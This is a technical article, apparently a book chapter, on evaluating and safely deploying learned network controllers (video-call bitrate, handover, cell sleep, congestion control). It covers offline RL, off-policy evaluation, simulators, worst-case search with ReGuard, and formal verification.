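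Two calls can look identical and then encounter different network capacities, so Mowgli estimates a distribution of returns for each action, represented by 128 points, instead of a single average. The 90th-percentile freeze rate was 9.9 times higher without this distribution and 11.3 times higher, or about 32%, without the CQL penalty.

Agarwal and colleagues had no access to a commercial service, so they made their own logs by running Google's controller over emulated links. The links replayed 87 hours of network capacity recorded on American broadband and Norwegian 3G. The team split the recordings into one-minute pieces and kept a fifth of them for testing. Mowgli achieved a bitrate 15% to 39% higher than Google's controller did and a freeze rate 60% to 100% lower, depending on the percentile. Some freezing still occurred. At the 75th percentile, for example, the rate fell from 2.09% to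 0.77%.

The team also tested a version on real 4G networks, trained on eight hours of logs from Princeton and San Jose. They alternated it with Google's controller, so neither always went first. In those two cities, its bitrate ranged from 3% higher than that of Google's controller to 2.1 times as high. In New York and Nashville, which weren't in the logs, it was 2% to 21% higher. The difference in freezes was not statistically significant, with 120 runs per controller in each setting. Freezes are rare, so a real reduction could have gone undetected, but the large cut in freezes has been shown only in emulation.

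### Random radio conditions

Helson and colleagues compared CQL with two sequence models in a small simulated network, where five users moved among three base stations. Each station had a signal threshold above which users connected to it, and the policy could raise, lower or hold each threshold. The training data held 100,000 steps, half from a well-trained reinforcement learner and half from an earlier, mediocre version of it. On the scale below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the well-trained learner:

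| Method | Limited movement | Wide movement | Wide movement and fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 95.1 | 81.5 | 47.7 |
| Critic-guided version | 95.6 | 83.0 | 80.4 |
| CQL | 94.6 | 84.8 | 94.0 |

Most of these gaps are too small to support a ranking, although Helson and colleagues recommend CQL as the default. Each score is an average of 30 runs, and in the last two columns the standard deviation between runs was 47 to 66 points, so each average there is uncertain by about 10 points. Only the Decision Transformer's drop under fading stands out clearly. That drop fits the lucky-return problem, since fading made the rewards random while the policy saw only averaged signals. Each condition has its own scale, so CQL's higher score under fading doesn't mean that fading helped.

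When the team removed half of the well-trained learner's records, the Decision Transformer dropped to 59.9 while CQL stayed at 81.4. This suggests that sequence models need good examples more than CQL does, and an operator whose only controller is mediocre has few good examples in its records.

The handover study by Alizadeh and colleagues complicates the picture, because there luck misled CQL. CQL was the method that fell behind the incumbent rule until the team removed the suspiciously flawless runs, while the Decision Transformer needed no such cleaning. The training data covered four traffic loads and speeds of 4, 50 and 120 km/h. At the new speeds of 25 and 85 km/h, the results relative to the rule were:

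| Traffic load | CQL, after cleaning | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (in the training data) | +7% | +4% |
| 0.5 (new) | +4% | −1% |

These are modest gains in a simulator, for one type of cell boundary. At the higher load, CQL's results also varied more than the rule's, with a standard deviation of 15.8 compared with 10.1. The Decision Transformer beat the rule on the training conditions when it received four past steps, but fell slightly behind with three. The two Ericsson studies give an operator reason to train both kinds of model and compare them rather than trust either by default.

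### Is conservative training safe?

Conservative training keeps the policy's actions close to those in the records, which prevents the worst extrapolation errors but doesn't guarantee any level of service. Researchers still often describe these methods as safe. Vannella and colleagues, for instance, conclude that theirs can "achieve safety at any instant of the execution", but they measured a better reward than the incumbent's in a simulator.

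CQL has a formal guarantee, but it is too loose to be useful here. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained policy falls short of the incumbent by no more than a certain margin. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each situation and grows with 1/(1 − γ)². With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99, three actions, 10,000 visits to every situation, and the theorem's unspecified constants set to 1, the part of the margin that comes from limited data is 346, even if the new policy is identical to the incumbent. No policy can earn a total discounted reward above 100, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any possible result. Reducing that part of the margin to 1 would take about 1.2 billion visits to each situation.

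The penalty also applies only to situations in the records. Agarwal and colleagues trained a Mowgli policy on logs from 4G and 5G links and ran it on the broadband and 3G links. Its median bitrate was 46% lower than that of a policy trained for those links, and its 75th-percentile freeze rate was 40 times higher, at about 31%. Google's controller had a rate of 2.09% on the same links. These results seem to contradict their statement that Mowgli learns to mimic Google's controller where log data is scarce. The penalty had kept the policy close to that controller's actions on fast links, which did not protect it on slow ones. Training a policy on both sets of logs fixed the problem, reducing the rate to 1.00%.

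Even with perfect coverage, training would only maximise the reward, which is rarely the same as what the operator has promised. Mowgli's reward is twice the throughput (as a fraction of 6 Mbps), minus the delay in seconds and the share of packets lost, with no term for freezes. An extra 1 Mbps therefore offsets an extra 333 milliseconds of delay, although Agarwal and colleagues put the limit for interactive conversation at 400 milliseconds. Even a conservative learner would accept longer delays for more throughput if the records showed that doing so raised the reward.

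## Estimating how a new controller will perform before it acts

Offline training produces a policy and estimates of its value. These estimates are poor predictors of live performance because ordinary Q-learning inflates them and CQL deliberately lowers them. The operator needs a separate estimate before the policy controls live traffic. An engineer can get one by reweighting the historical records, building a model of the network from them, or running the policy in a simulator.

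### Reweighting the old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records of a different one. The simplest method uses the stretches in which the incumbent happened to do what the new policy would have done. The new policy would produce such stretches more often than the incumbent did, so each one counts extra. Statisticians call this importance sampling:

estimate = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

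Here n is the number of records and Gᵢ is the return of record i. At each step, π(a | s) is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, and μ(a | s) is the incumbent's. The weight wᵢ is the product of the ratios π(a | s) / μ(a | s) over every step in record i.

Suppose the new policy is deterministic, and the incumbent chooses partly at random and picks the new policy's action 80% of the time. Each step on which they agree multiplies a record's weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a single disagreement makes the weight zero. A 20-step record has about a 1.2% chance (0.8²⁰) of keeping a nonzero weight, which is then about 87. For a 100-step record, the chance is about one in 5 billion.

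A bandwidth estimator takes 20 steps in 1.2 seconds and 1,000 in a one-minute call, so the method can't evaluate whole calls. For a handover controller that decides every half hour, 20 steps last ten hours, which may be long enough to judge an offset. But 1,000 cells produce only 2,400 of these 20-step records a day, of which about 28 would remain.

A common refinement weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step. The estimate of the reward at step 5 can then use the 33% of records that match up to that point, but the refinement helps little with rewards late in the record.

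### How sure is the estimate?

An operator should act on a lower confidence bound, a value that the policy's true average probably exceeds. Imagine 10,000 records of 20 steps, each with a return between 0 and 1, and an incumbent that averages 0.65. About 115 records survive. Their returns average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Three standard calculations give very different bounds:

| Calculation | Estimate | 95% lower bound |
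|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum of the weights | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Divide by n, assume a normal distribution | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Divide by n, assume only that weighted returns lie between 0 and 87 | 0.70 | −0.36 |

All the surviving records have equal weight here, so the first calculation averages the returns of those 115 records. The second also depends on how many records survive. If 130 had survived by chance, its estimate would have been 0.79. The third uses Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts 87 · √(ln 20 / 2n) from the estimate. It makes the fewest assumptions, but its lower bound is below zero, which is useless because no return can be negative.

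The first bound is the most practical, but it can miss rare disasters. If one record in 200 under the new policy would be a disaster, there is a 56% chance that none of the 115 surviving records is one. The bound also holds only if the records are independent. If the 115 records come from only five cells, the engineer has closer to five independent observations.

Testing many policies makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 policies that are all only as good as the incumbent, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team should choose a policy using one part of the records and calculate its bound using another.

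### When the incumbent is deterministic

Agarwal and colleagues point out that production logs usually come from one deterministic policy. If a new policy agrees with this incumbent 80% of the time, the two choose the same action in 80% of situations and different actions in the rest. Where they differ, the incumbent has zero probability of taking the new policy's action, so that action's weight would be 1/0, which is undefined.

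Software may still return a number, because it calculates ratios only for actions that occur in the records. Each ratio is 1 if the two policies agree and 0 otherwise, so dividing the weighted total by the sum of the ratios gives the incumbent's average result on records where the new policy would have taken the same action. If the new handover policy differs from the rule only on troubled boundaries, the estimate uses only records from calm ones and looks excellent.

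Doubly robust estimation fills part of the gap with a model. The calculation runs backwards from the end of each record, where DR is zero:

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · [ rₜ + γ · DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here ρₜ is the ratio π/μ at step t. Q̂ estimates the new policy's action values and is fitted to the records, and V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the actions the new policy would take in s. The final estimate is the first-step DR value, averaged over all records.

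For example, suppose the model predicts a reward of 4.0 for the new policy's action in each of 100 one-step records. The incumbent took that action in 80 of them, with probability 0.8 each time, and the reward averaged 3.7. Each of those 80 records gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the average correction over all 100 records is 0.8 × 1.25 × (3.7 − 4.0) = −0.3, which lowers the estimate to 3.7. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the incumbent's probabilities or the model's values are correct. It also varies less than importance sampling when the model is good, because the weights multiply the model's errors rather than the whole return.

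If the incumbent controller is deterministic, ρ is zero wherever the new controller would choose a different action, so the model's errors go uncorrected in the cases where it is least reliable. Neither method removes confounding.

### Logging a little randomness

An operator can obtain the missing weights by adding a little randomness to the incumbent controller's choices and recording the probability of each choice when it is made. In the handover case, the controller could follow its rule 95% of the time and otherwise pick one of its three actions with equal probability. Every action would then have a probability of at least 1.67%, so no weight on a single decision could exceed 60.

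A network of 1,000 cells, with one decision per cell every half hour, makes 48,000 decisions a day. If the new policy disagrees with the rule on a fifth of them, the random draws select its preferred action in about 160 of those cases each day, which gives the operator about 4,800 trials of the disputed actions in a month. Collecting them requires about 1,600 departures from the rule each day, each of 1 or 2 dB, and the operator can exclude cells that have no room for error.

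These trials measure the effect of one changed decision but are little help in evaluating a whole sequence, because the chance that a 20-step record with four disagreements would match the new policy is about 1 in 22 million. To evaluate sequences, the operator can randomly assign each call, or each cell for a day, to one of several trusted controllers, drawing only once per session. With four equally likely controllers, the weight is 4 however long the session lasts. But this directly evaluates only the controllers included in the draw.

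A bandwidth estimate is a continuous number, so the new policy and the incumbent almost never choose the same value. The engineer can group rates into bands, or multiply the incumbent's estimate by a random factor and use probability densities in the weights. A factor between 0.95 and 1.05 would disrupt calls little, but it would provide evidence only about policies whose estimates stay within 5% of the incumbent's, which excludes most useful improvements.

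### Models learned from records

A learned network model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. An engineer can run the new policy in this model by alternating between the policy's action and the model's prediction. This gives a performance estimate even if the policy takes actions the existing controller never took, but the records contain no direct evidence that the model's predictions for those actions are right.

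*2OffRAN* (2025) applies this approach to handover. It describes collecting performance figures, and records of which phone used which base station, from networks that run established handover methods. This data is used to train both a deep Q-learning policy and a neural network that models the radio network. The model is then used to evaluate the policy before deployment. The abstract reports better throughput, fairness and load balancing than traditional methods, but doesn't specify whether the gains were simulated or measured on a live network, so the results don't establish live performance. One drawback is that the policy and the model are trained on the same data, so both lack data on any action missing from it.

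*Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues at Ericsson, 2026) examines when to put radio equipment to sleep. Several frequency bands cover the same area, so the network can switch off a "capacity" cell at quiet times and move its users to a "coverage" cell that stays on. Every hour, the controller tries out possible sequences of on and off commands in the learned model and applies the first command of the best sequence. It aims to maximize sleep time while keeping average throughput in the coverage cell above 50 or 60 megabits per second.

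Every result in which the controller acted on the network comes from a simulator with 21 sectors and 2,000 users. The training data covered 100 simulated networks for nine days each, with cells switched on and off at random, so it was more varied than any operator's records would be. In ten new four-day scenarios, every version of a reinforcement learner trained in the same simulator did worse than at least one version of the model-based controller, considering both sleep time and throughput violations.

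The live-network data covers 150 sectors for six months, but the researchers used it only for prediction and replay. They calculated what the controller would have done in one recorded week and applied none of it. They also assumed the worst case for load, in which the coverage cell takes on all the traffic of a sleeping cell:

| Controller | Sleep per day | Share of samples with coverage cell at 60% load or more |
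|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 4.5 hours | 0.4% |
| Deterministic model, 50 Mbit/s limit | 18.4 hours | 1.9% |
| Deterministic model, 60 Mbit/s limit | 13.4 hours | 1.1% |
| Stochastic model, 50 Mbit/s limit | 16.0 hours | 2.2% |
| Stochastic model, 60 Mbit/s limit | 11.0 hours | 1.5% |

The replay can't show what would have happened to throughput, which the controller is supposed to protect. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that the model and the constraints may need more work before field deployment.

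### How a policy exploits a faulty model

The live data also revealed a serious fault in one of the models. When the controller proposed switching a cell off, a standard regression model still predicted roughly the load recorded with the cell on, although the correct load was zero. A second model, built so that a sleeping cell must have no load, correctly predicted zero. Yet the two models had about the same average prediction error on the live data. A model can predict the network well under the incumbent without accounting for the controller's actions, because most hours under the incumbent look much like the hour before.

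Suppose a coverage cell must provide at least 50 megabits per second, and it provides 55 when its capacity cell is on and 40 when the capacity cell is off. A model that ignores the off command predicts 55 either way. The controller therefore switches the capacity cell off all day, and the model predicts 24 hours of sleep with no violations. In the real network, the coverage cell would fall below the minimum every hour. Maximising predicted performance leads the controller to actions whose harm the model misses, even if the controller has no information about the fault.

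This may have affected the published figures. According to the paper's text, the table's two deterministic rows come from the regression model, the kind that ignored off commands. Unless that is a misprint, the 18.4 hours of sleep may partly reflect a model that predicted no harm from sleep. Bouton and colleagues describe sleep between 1 and 7 a.m. as standard in live networks. If this network's incumbent kept those hours, the records contain no sleeping cells for at least 12 of the 18.4 hours, whether or not there is a misprint.

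Random errors are also a problem, because picking the option with the highest prediction favours overestimates, as in Q-learning. The controller samples 100 sequences in each round of planning. If the errors in their predicted throughputs were independent, with a standard deviation of 5 megabits per second, the largest overestimate would average about 12.5 megabits per second.

Bouton and colleagues reduce the problem by training several models and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty. In one simulated example, a single model failed to predict a drop in throughput that its controller then caused, leading to two violations. A stochastic ensemble, which also estimates a range of outcomes, predicted the drop, and its controller reactivated the cell in time. But models trained on the same records can all make the same mistake and so show no disagreement. A stronger test compares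 the predicted change in throughput with the change measured in real interventions left out of training, such as randomised switch-offs.

### Simulators and digital twins

Engineers can also build a simulator of the network from their knowledge of radio, protocols and traffic. A digital twin is a simulator that they fit to one particular network and keep updating from its measurements. Ericsson partly fitted its simulator to a live network by taking traffic patterns from that network and scaling them until the distribution of simulated load matched the real one. But the simulator leaves out the rapid wake-ups that real base stations perform when load rises. A simulator that matches the load under the old controller may also still respond incorrectly to a new one.

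The best-known evidence on this gap comes from the randomised trial by Yan and colleagues, which ran on Puffer, their public television-streaming website. A streaming controller picks the quality of each short piece of video before sending it, and viewers didn't know which controller they had. The main part of the trial covered 637,189 streams over eight months of 2019:

| Controller | How it works | Time stalled | Picture quality (SSIM, higher is better) |
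|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | A simple rule based on how much video the player has stored | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | A planner with a predictor trained on Puffer's own traffic | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Pensieve had performed better than BBA in earlier emulation, but on Puffer its picture quality was worse and the difference in stalls was within the margin of error. The comparison puts Pensieve at a slight disadvantage because it optimises bitrate rather than the measure of picture quality in the table. A version of Fugu trained in emulation performed far worse on Puffer than every other controller.

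Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on network traces from Puffer to test whether its original training traces were the problem. The results were broadly similar, and Pensieve still lost to the simple rule, so something other than the choice of traces was wrong.

### Why replaying real traffic can mislead

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) identifies one cause. A typical streaming simulator replays the download speeds that real viewers achieved and assumes that a new controller would have achieved the same speeds. But a download takes time to reach full speed, so large pieces of video download at higher average speeds than small ones on the same link.

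Suppose a link carries 5 megabits per second after a start-up delay of 0.2 seconds. The existing controller requests a 1-megabit piece of video, which takes 0.4 seconds to arrive, so the log records a speed of 2.5 megabits per second. The new controller would request 8 megabits for the same two seconds of video. This would take 1.8 seconds, so playback could continue indefinitely. The simulator uses the logged speed, so it predicts 3.2 seconds. The stored video in the simulation therefore shrinks by 1.2 seconds with each piece, and the simulator soon predicts a stall that would not happen on the real link.

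When a simulator of this kind ran BBA on Puffer traces from a different controller, the predicted amounts of stored video looked more like the other controller's than BBA's. CausalSim instead estimates the hidden condition of the link, then predicts the speed the new choice would have produced. This method depends on random assignment, which gave each Puffer controller the same mix of links on average. If the links are reconstructed correctly, their mix should therefore look the same whichever controller produced the records.

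Researchers used CausalSim to retune an existing controller and then ran it on Puffer. An ordinary simulator had predicted that the retuned controller would cause 1.34 times as many stalls as BBA, but in live use it caused 0.7 times as many. An operator relying on the ordinary simulator would have rejected a good controller.

CausalSim's predictions of stall rates were off by up to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the ordinary simulator. Even an error of 28% is larger than the gains expected from many proposed controllers. The method also assumes that the controller doesn't change the hidden conditions. This is reasonable for one viewer on a large network, but much less so for a handover controller, which moves traffic into neighbouring cells.

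### Can simulator training still work?

*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how Facebook trained controllers in a simulator that replayed logged bandwidth, then deployed them. According to Yan and colleagues, the live test covered 30 million streams and showed no change in stalls beyond statistical noise.

Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Plume* that simulator training fails partly because difficult links are rare in the data. In two months of Puffer traces, less than 6.5% were slow, meaning that their average speed was below the bitrate of the highest-quality video. Plume groups traces by their characteristics and adjusts how often training uses each group. Even a crude version that trained on half slow and half fast traces improved results on slow links without lowering the overall score.

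Patel and colleagues' controller, Gelato, ran on Puffer for more than a year. They report that it had 78% fewer stalls than Fugu and 75% fewer than the controller tuned with CausalSim, along with better picture quality. Gelato's developers reported these results themselves, but the data come from real viewers on a public platform. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning in a simulator can produce a strong live controller, despite Pensieve's failure.

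Gelato's success doesn't show that a simulator's predicted score is accurate, because a controller can learn useful behaviour in a simulator that gets the stall rate badly wrong. An engineer who trains on a mixture with extra slow links must also restore the real proportions before estimating average performance. Streaming is also more forgiving than a video call, because a player with up to 15 seconds of stored video can keep playing through a mistake that would freeze a call.

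### Deciding whether to move to live inputs

The next step is shadow mode, in which the policy runs on live inputs while the operator records its outputs without applying them. A wrong estimate here wastes computing and engineers' time but drops no calls, so the threshold for entering shadow mode can be lower than the threshold for giving the policy control.

If the incumbent's choices include recorded randomness, the operator can use off-policy evaluation. A reasonable rule is to proceed when the 95% lower bound on the new controller's average is no more than a small margin below the incumbent's average. With an incumbent at 0.65 and a margin of 0.02, the bound must reach 0.63. The engineer should fix the margin and the calculation before seeing the results. In the earlier example, the first calculation passes and the second fails, so choosing between them afterwards would let the engineer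 decide the result. The engineer should also require at least 100 independent surviving records for each important group, such as callers on slow mobile links. A group with 100 records and no failures could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

If the current controller is deterministic, the estimate has to come from a model or simulator, and the engineer should first measure how large its errors can be. Alomar and colleagues did this by hiding one controller's records and predicting its results from the other controllers' records. An operator can do the same with an older controller whose live results it still has. The new controller's predicted gain should exceed the largest error in these tests.

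Suppose the simulator underestimated an older controller's stall rate by 28%, and it now predicts that a new policy will cause 15% fewer stalls than the incumbent. The new policy's true stall rate could be as high as 0.85/0.72, or 1.18 times the incumbent's, so the prediction doesn't establish an improvement. If the predicted cut is 40%, the true rate could be at most 0.6/0.72, or 0.83 times the incumbent's, and the policy passes. This calculation assumes the simulator's error will be no larger for the new policy, which is optimistic if the new policy differs from the incumbent more than the older controller did.

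An operator without randomized logs or an older controller to test against can't measure the uncertainty of the estimate. The operator can still run the policy in shadow mode, where it can't harm the network, but shouldn't treat the simulator's score as a reason to give the policy control. Shadow mode would at least show where the policy disagrees with the current controller, and the operator could then add randomness to the current controller's choices in those situations.

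## Searching for the network conditions in which a controller fails

The estimates described so far are mostly averages, which can hide rare failures, and a sample of records may not include any of those failures. If a new controller failed badly in one in 2,000 sessions, a service with a million sessions a day would have 500 such failures daily.

An engineer can look for conditions in which a controller fails by running it in an emulator or simulator and varying the link. Searching for the lowest reward tends to turn up outages, in which every controller does badly, so a low score there isn't evidence of a fault in the controller being tested.

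### Regret as the test

Regret is the gap between what a controller achieved and the best result achievable under the same conditions. Nobody can calculate the best achievable result on a realistic network, so the engineer substitutes the best of several known controllers. Here is an invented example with two widely used congestion controllers, BBR and Cubic, which decide how fast a sender puts data onto the network:

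| Conditions | New controller | BBR | Cubic | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-outage | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Slow, steady link | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Fast link, occasional random loss | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A search for low reward would return the near-outage, while a search for high regret would return the fast link with random loss. Measuring regret against more than one reference matters because each has its own weaknesses. Against Cubic alone, the regret on the fast link would be only 0.10.

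### ReGuard's two-level search

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, turned this idea into a tool called ReGuard. A scenario e is a sequence of network conditions, such as the bandwidth, loss and delay in each interval. If J(π; e) is the total reward that policy π earns in scenario e, its regret is:

R(e) = max over π′ in Π of J(π′; e) − J(π; e)

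The inner level of the search runs the set of reference controllers, Π, in a scenario and keeps the best score. The outer level is a second reinforcement learner that chooses the network conditions. Its reward is the regret, which is the gap between that best score and the tested controller's score, so it learns to build scenarios in which the tested controller does much worse than it could. The engineer limits the scenarios, for example by setting a maximum loss rate.

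The search comes with a bound:

R(scenario found) ≥ R(worst scenario) − ε − δ

The first error term, ε, is how far the outer search falls short of the highest regret it could have found with the references it used. The second, δ, is how far those references fall short of the best policy in Π, measured in the true worst scenario. If the search finds a regret of 0.60, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, the worst possible regret is at most 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.75.

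In practice, nobody knows ε, because the outer learner can get stuck and Hè and colleagues don't claim that any particular algorithm comes within a given ε of the best. The other term, δ, depends on which policies Π counts as achievable. If Π contains just three heuristics and ReGuard runs all three, δ is zero, but the bound then ignores any better controller outside Π. If Π contains every possible policy, δ is unknown. The lower limit needs neither term, because a measured regret of 0.60 shows that the worst-case regret is at least 0.60.

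### What the search found

Hè and colleagues tested three learned controllers. Pensieve, which lost to a simple rule on Puffer, chooses video quality. Sage is a congestion controller trained offline, and Park assigns incoming jobs to ten servers of different speeds. This table gives the average gap between each controller and its reference, with Pensieve's figures converted from logarithms into approximate reward points:

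| Scenarios | Pensieve | Sage | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces | 12 points | 1.66% | 0.29% |
| Best rival search | 10,000 points | 40.66% | 7.05% |
| ReGuard | 69,000 points | 63.84% | 43.49% |
| ReGuard, after three rounds of fixes | 17 points | 3.78% | 2.43% |

Sage's most striking failure was on a fast link with intermittent packet loss, where its throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. It also recovered slowly from sudden drops in capacity. When a link fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, Sage cut the number of packets it allowed in transit from 261 to 11, and took 9.15 seconds to return to half the original number. BBR was back to 1,342 packets within a tenth of a second. The benefit of BBR's faster recovery depends on how long the link stayed slow, because 1,342 packets take about 3 seconds to cross a 5 Mbps link.

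Park's flaw was easier to interpret. In ReGuard's scenarios, Park sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, even though at least one fast server was idle for 98% of its decisions. On ordinary workloads, it sent 6% of jobs to that slow server.

### Why retraining didn't fix Sage

To fix such failures, Hè and colleagues trained Sage further on the scenarios where it had failed. It recovered only part of the lost throughput in the lossy scenario and performed worse on ordinary traffic. Across their retraining methods, the gap on ordinary traces grew by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about fifteenfold for Sage.

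They attribute this to shared weights, because an update that makes Sage send faster during random loss also changes how it behaves in other network conditions. Shared weights can also cause sudden collapses during live training.

The coverage of the retraining data may be another reason. The team retrained Sage on records of its own behaviour in the difficult scenarios, which mostly show it backing off, while ReGuard's fixes drew on what BBR and the other references did in the same scenarios. The comparison would have been fairer if the retraining data had also included the references' records.

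### Rules compiled from the failures

ReGuard leaves the neural network unchanged and adds rules that correct some of its actions. It compares the controller's decisions with those of the winning reference in each high-regret scenario, and labels each situation "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". A rule-learning program then looks for combinations of readings that predict the label, using percentiles from ordinary traffic as thresholds.

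One rule limits Pensieve to bitrates below 750 kilobits per second when the stored video and a recent throughput reading are both in their lowest 10%, a recent download delay is in its highest 5%, and the next piece of video is unusually large. Pensieve still chooses the bitrate it ranks highest among those a rule allows. A rule for Sage raises or lowers the sending rate by a fixed step. If no rule matches, the controller's action is left unchanged.

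In the first round, the rules closed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. They also reduced the gap on ordinary traces by 19% to 36%. The checks were fast enough for live use, since Sage's decisions took about 41% of its 10-millisecond interval without the rules and at most 50% with them.

The rules also helped in scenarios that other search tools had found. They closed 90% to 99% of Sage's gap in two sets of these scenarios, but only 22% of Pensieve's in one set and 36% of Park's in another. ReGuard then searched again for failures of the protected controller and relearned the rules from all the evidence gathered so far. After three rounds, the gaps it could find were close to those on ordinary traffic.

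### How far to trust these results

Only the results for Park and Sage match the range in the headline claim, which is that all three controllers lost 43% to 64% of achievable performance. Park's figure measures extra completion time, which reached 204% in the worst case, so it isn't a share of performance lost. Park's starting gap also differs between experiments, at 43.49% in one and 33.45% in another.

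Pensieve's figure is the hardest to interpret. It is measured against an oracle that knows the bandwidth of the next few downloads, which no real controller does, and some of the links were close to outages. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve chose 4,300 kilobits per second on a link carrying 1 kilobit per second, while the oracle chose 300. Four seconds of video would take nearly five hours to download at Pensieve's bitrate and 20 minutes at the oracle's. No viewer would wait for either, but the reward subtracts 4.3 points for every second of stalling, so this one decision puts Pensieve about 69,000 points behind the oracle, roughly the average gap in the table. Regret was supposed to filter out hopeless conditions, but it fails when the penalty has no upper limit.

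All the tests ran in simulation or emulation on one server. The evidence is strongest for Sage, because ReGuard ran the real Linux congestion-control software and the references were controllers an operator could use. Even for Sage, the small gap after three rounds could mean either that few failures remain or that the outer learner has become worse at finding them.

### What formal verification can prove

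A search tries scenarios one at a time. Formal verification instead treats the neural network as a set of equations and uses a solver to check whether any input in a stated range can produce a forbidden output. The solver finds such an input, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

*Verifying learning-augmented systems* (2021) introduced whiRL, a tool that applies this method to network controllers. The first version followed the controller for a limited number of steps, so it could find violations but not rule them out over longer runs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) extended it with k-induction in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To prove that a controller will eventually raise its rate on an excellent link, the solver searches for k consecutive steps without an increase, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, the controller will always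 raise its rate within k steps on such a link, however long it runs.

whiRL checked two properties of Pensieve. The first, that it raises the video quality when conditions are excellent, was false. The second, that it lowers the quality when conditions are poor, held with k = 1 after about 20 minutes of computing. The formula proved is weaker than that description, because it only rules out choosing the highest of six bitrates when Pensieve has 4 seconds of stored video and recent downloads took between 4 and 15 seconds each. ReGuard's near-outages, where a download takes at least 20 minutes, are far outside this range, so Pensieve can satisfy the formula and still fail there.

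Longer horizons quickly require much more computation because the solver needs another copy of the neural network for each step. Amir and colleagues proved one property of Aurora, a congestion controller with only 48 hidden neurons, in seconds with k = 2. Another property, with k = 5, took about 4.5 hours. Five decisions by a bandwidth estimator cover only 0.3 seconds of a call.

A proof about throughput or stalls would also need equations for everything the controller interacts with, including queues, acknowledgements and the operating system's timing. Hè and colleagues consider this intractable for Sage. The whiRL proofs don't need these equations because they assume that conditions stay good or bad and cover only how the controller responds.

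Deciding on the correct response can be difficult too. Aurora's 4.5-hour proof shows that the controller eventually slows down if delay stays low while packets arrive at no more than half the rate it sends them. Slowing down is sensible on a link with a small buffer, which drops packets before a queue can form. One of ReGuard's rules makes Sage send faster when loss is very high, delay is low and little data is getting through. This is sensible if the loss is random, but random loss and a small buffer can produce similar readings. Hè and colleagues left fairness between several senders to future work, so their results can't show whether this rule would harm other traffic.

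Newer tools check wider ranges of inputs, but still only one decision at a time. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a policy given slightly different inputs. In a controller that divides radio capacity between network slices, changing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 of 30 units to 29. An average score would be unlikely to reveal this jump.

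All three properties checked for Aurora held when each input was limited to the middle 70% of its range, but failed over the full range. With nine inputs, the middle 70% of each covers only 4% of the combined space and leaves out the extremes. For Pensieve, many full-range checks hit the ten-minute time limit. A network with about a quarter as many parameters earned nearly the same reward and left 45% fewer checks unresolved, which is a good reason to keep controllers small.

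Developers can also use verification during training. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) starts from Orca, a learned congestion controller that could leave much of a link unused when its delay readings were off by as little as 5%. At each training step, C3 calculates a range containing every output the policy could give for a set of inputs, and lowers the reward if that range extends beyond the permitted one. High-percentile queueing delays were up to 78% lower than Orca's, with similar use of the link. The resulting proofs cover large parts of the input space, but not all of it.

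### Random testing, and what an empty search means

Random testing works surprisingly well. For Pensieve and Sage, it exposed larger gaps than three purpose-built search tools, and only ReGuard did better. Testing Park, however, required a guided search. Some adversarial methods alter the controller's readings instead of changing the network. Hè and colleagues point out that this can produce combinations of readings that could not occur on a real link, such as heavy queue losses on an uncongested path.

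Replaying a failure confirms that it happens in the emulator, but doesn't show how often the conditions occur or whether a real network would respond the same way. A search that finds no failures provides much weaker evidence. If 3,000 independent random scenarios produce no failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of scenarios drawn in the same way would fail. This bound doesn't cover conditions outside the sampled ranges, and the bad conditions may be more common in live traffic than in the random sample. The calculation also doesn't apply to a guided search, because each scenario depends on the ones before it.

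Computing time limits both approaches. If the detailed handover simulator takes three hours per run, 1,000 scenarios would take 125 days on one machine, and running any reference controllers would add to that.

### A short procedure

For a controller that runs quickly in emulation, an engineer could work as follows:

1. Take the range of each condition from live logs, including how fast it changes and which conditions occur together. Add a margin. If 99.9% of calls have less than 3% loss, search up to 5%.
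2. Choose several reference controllers, including the incumbent. Discard scenarios in which none of them gives a usable service, and cap the penalty for stalling.
3. Run a few thousand random scenarios, then a guided search from several different starting points. If the worst cases differ widely in severity, the search needs more time.
4. Replay the worst failures on a laboratory link, and count how often similar conditions appear in the live logs.
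5. Repeat the search after any change to the controller, including new rules.

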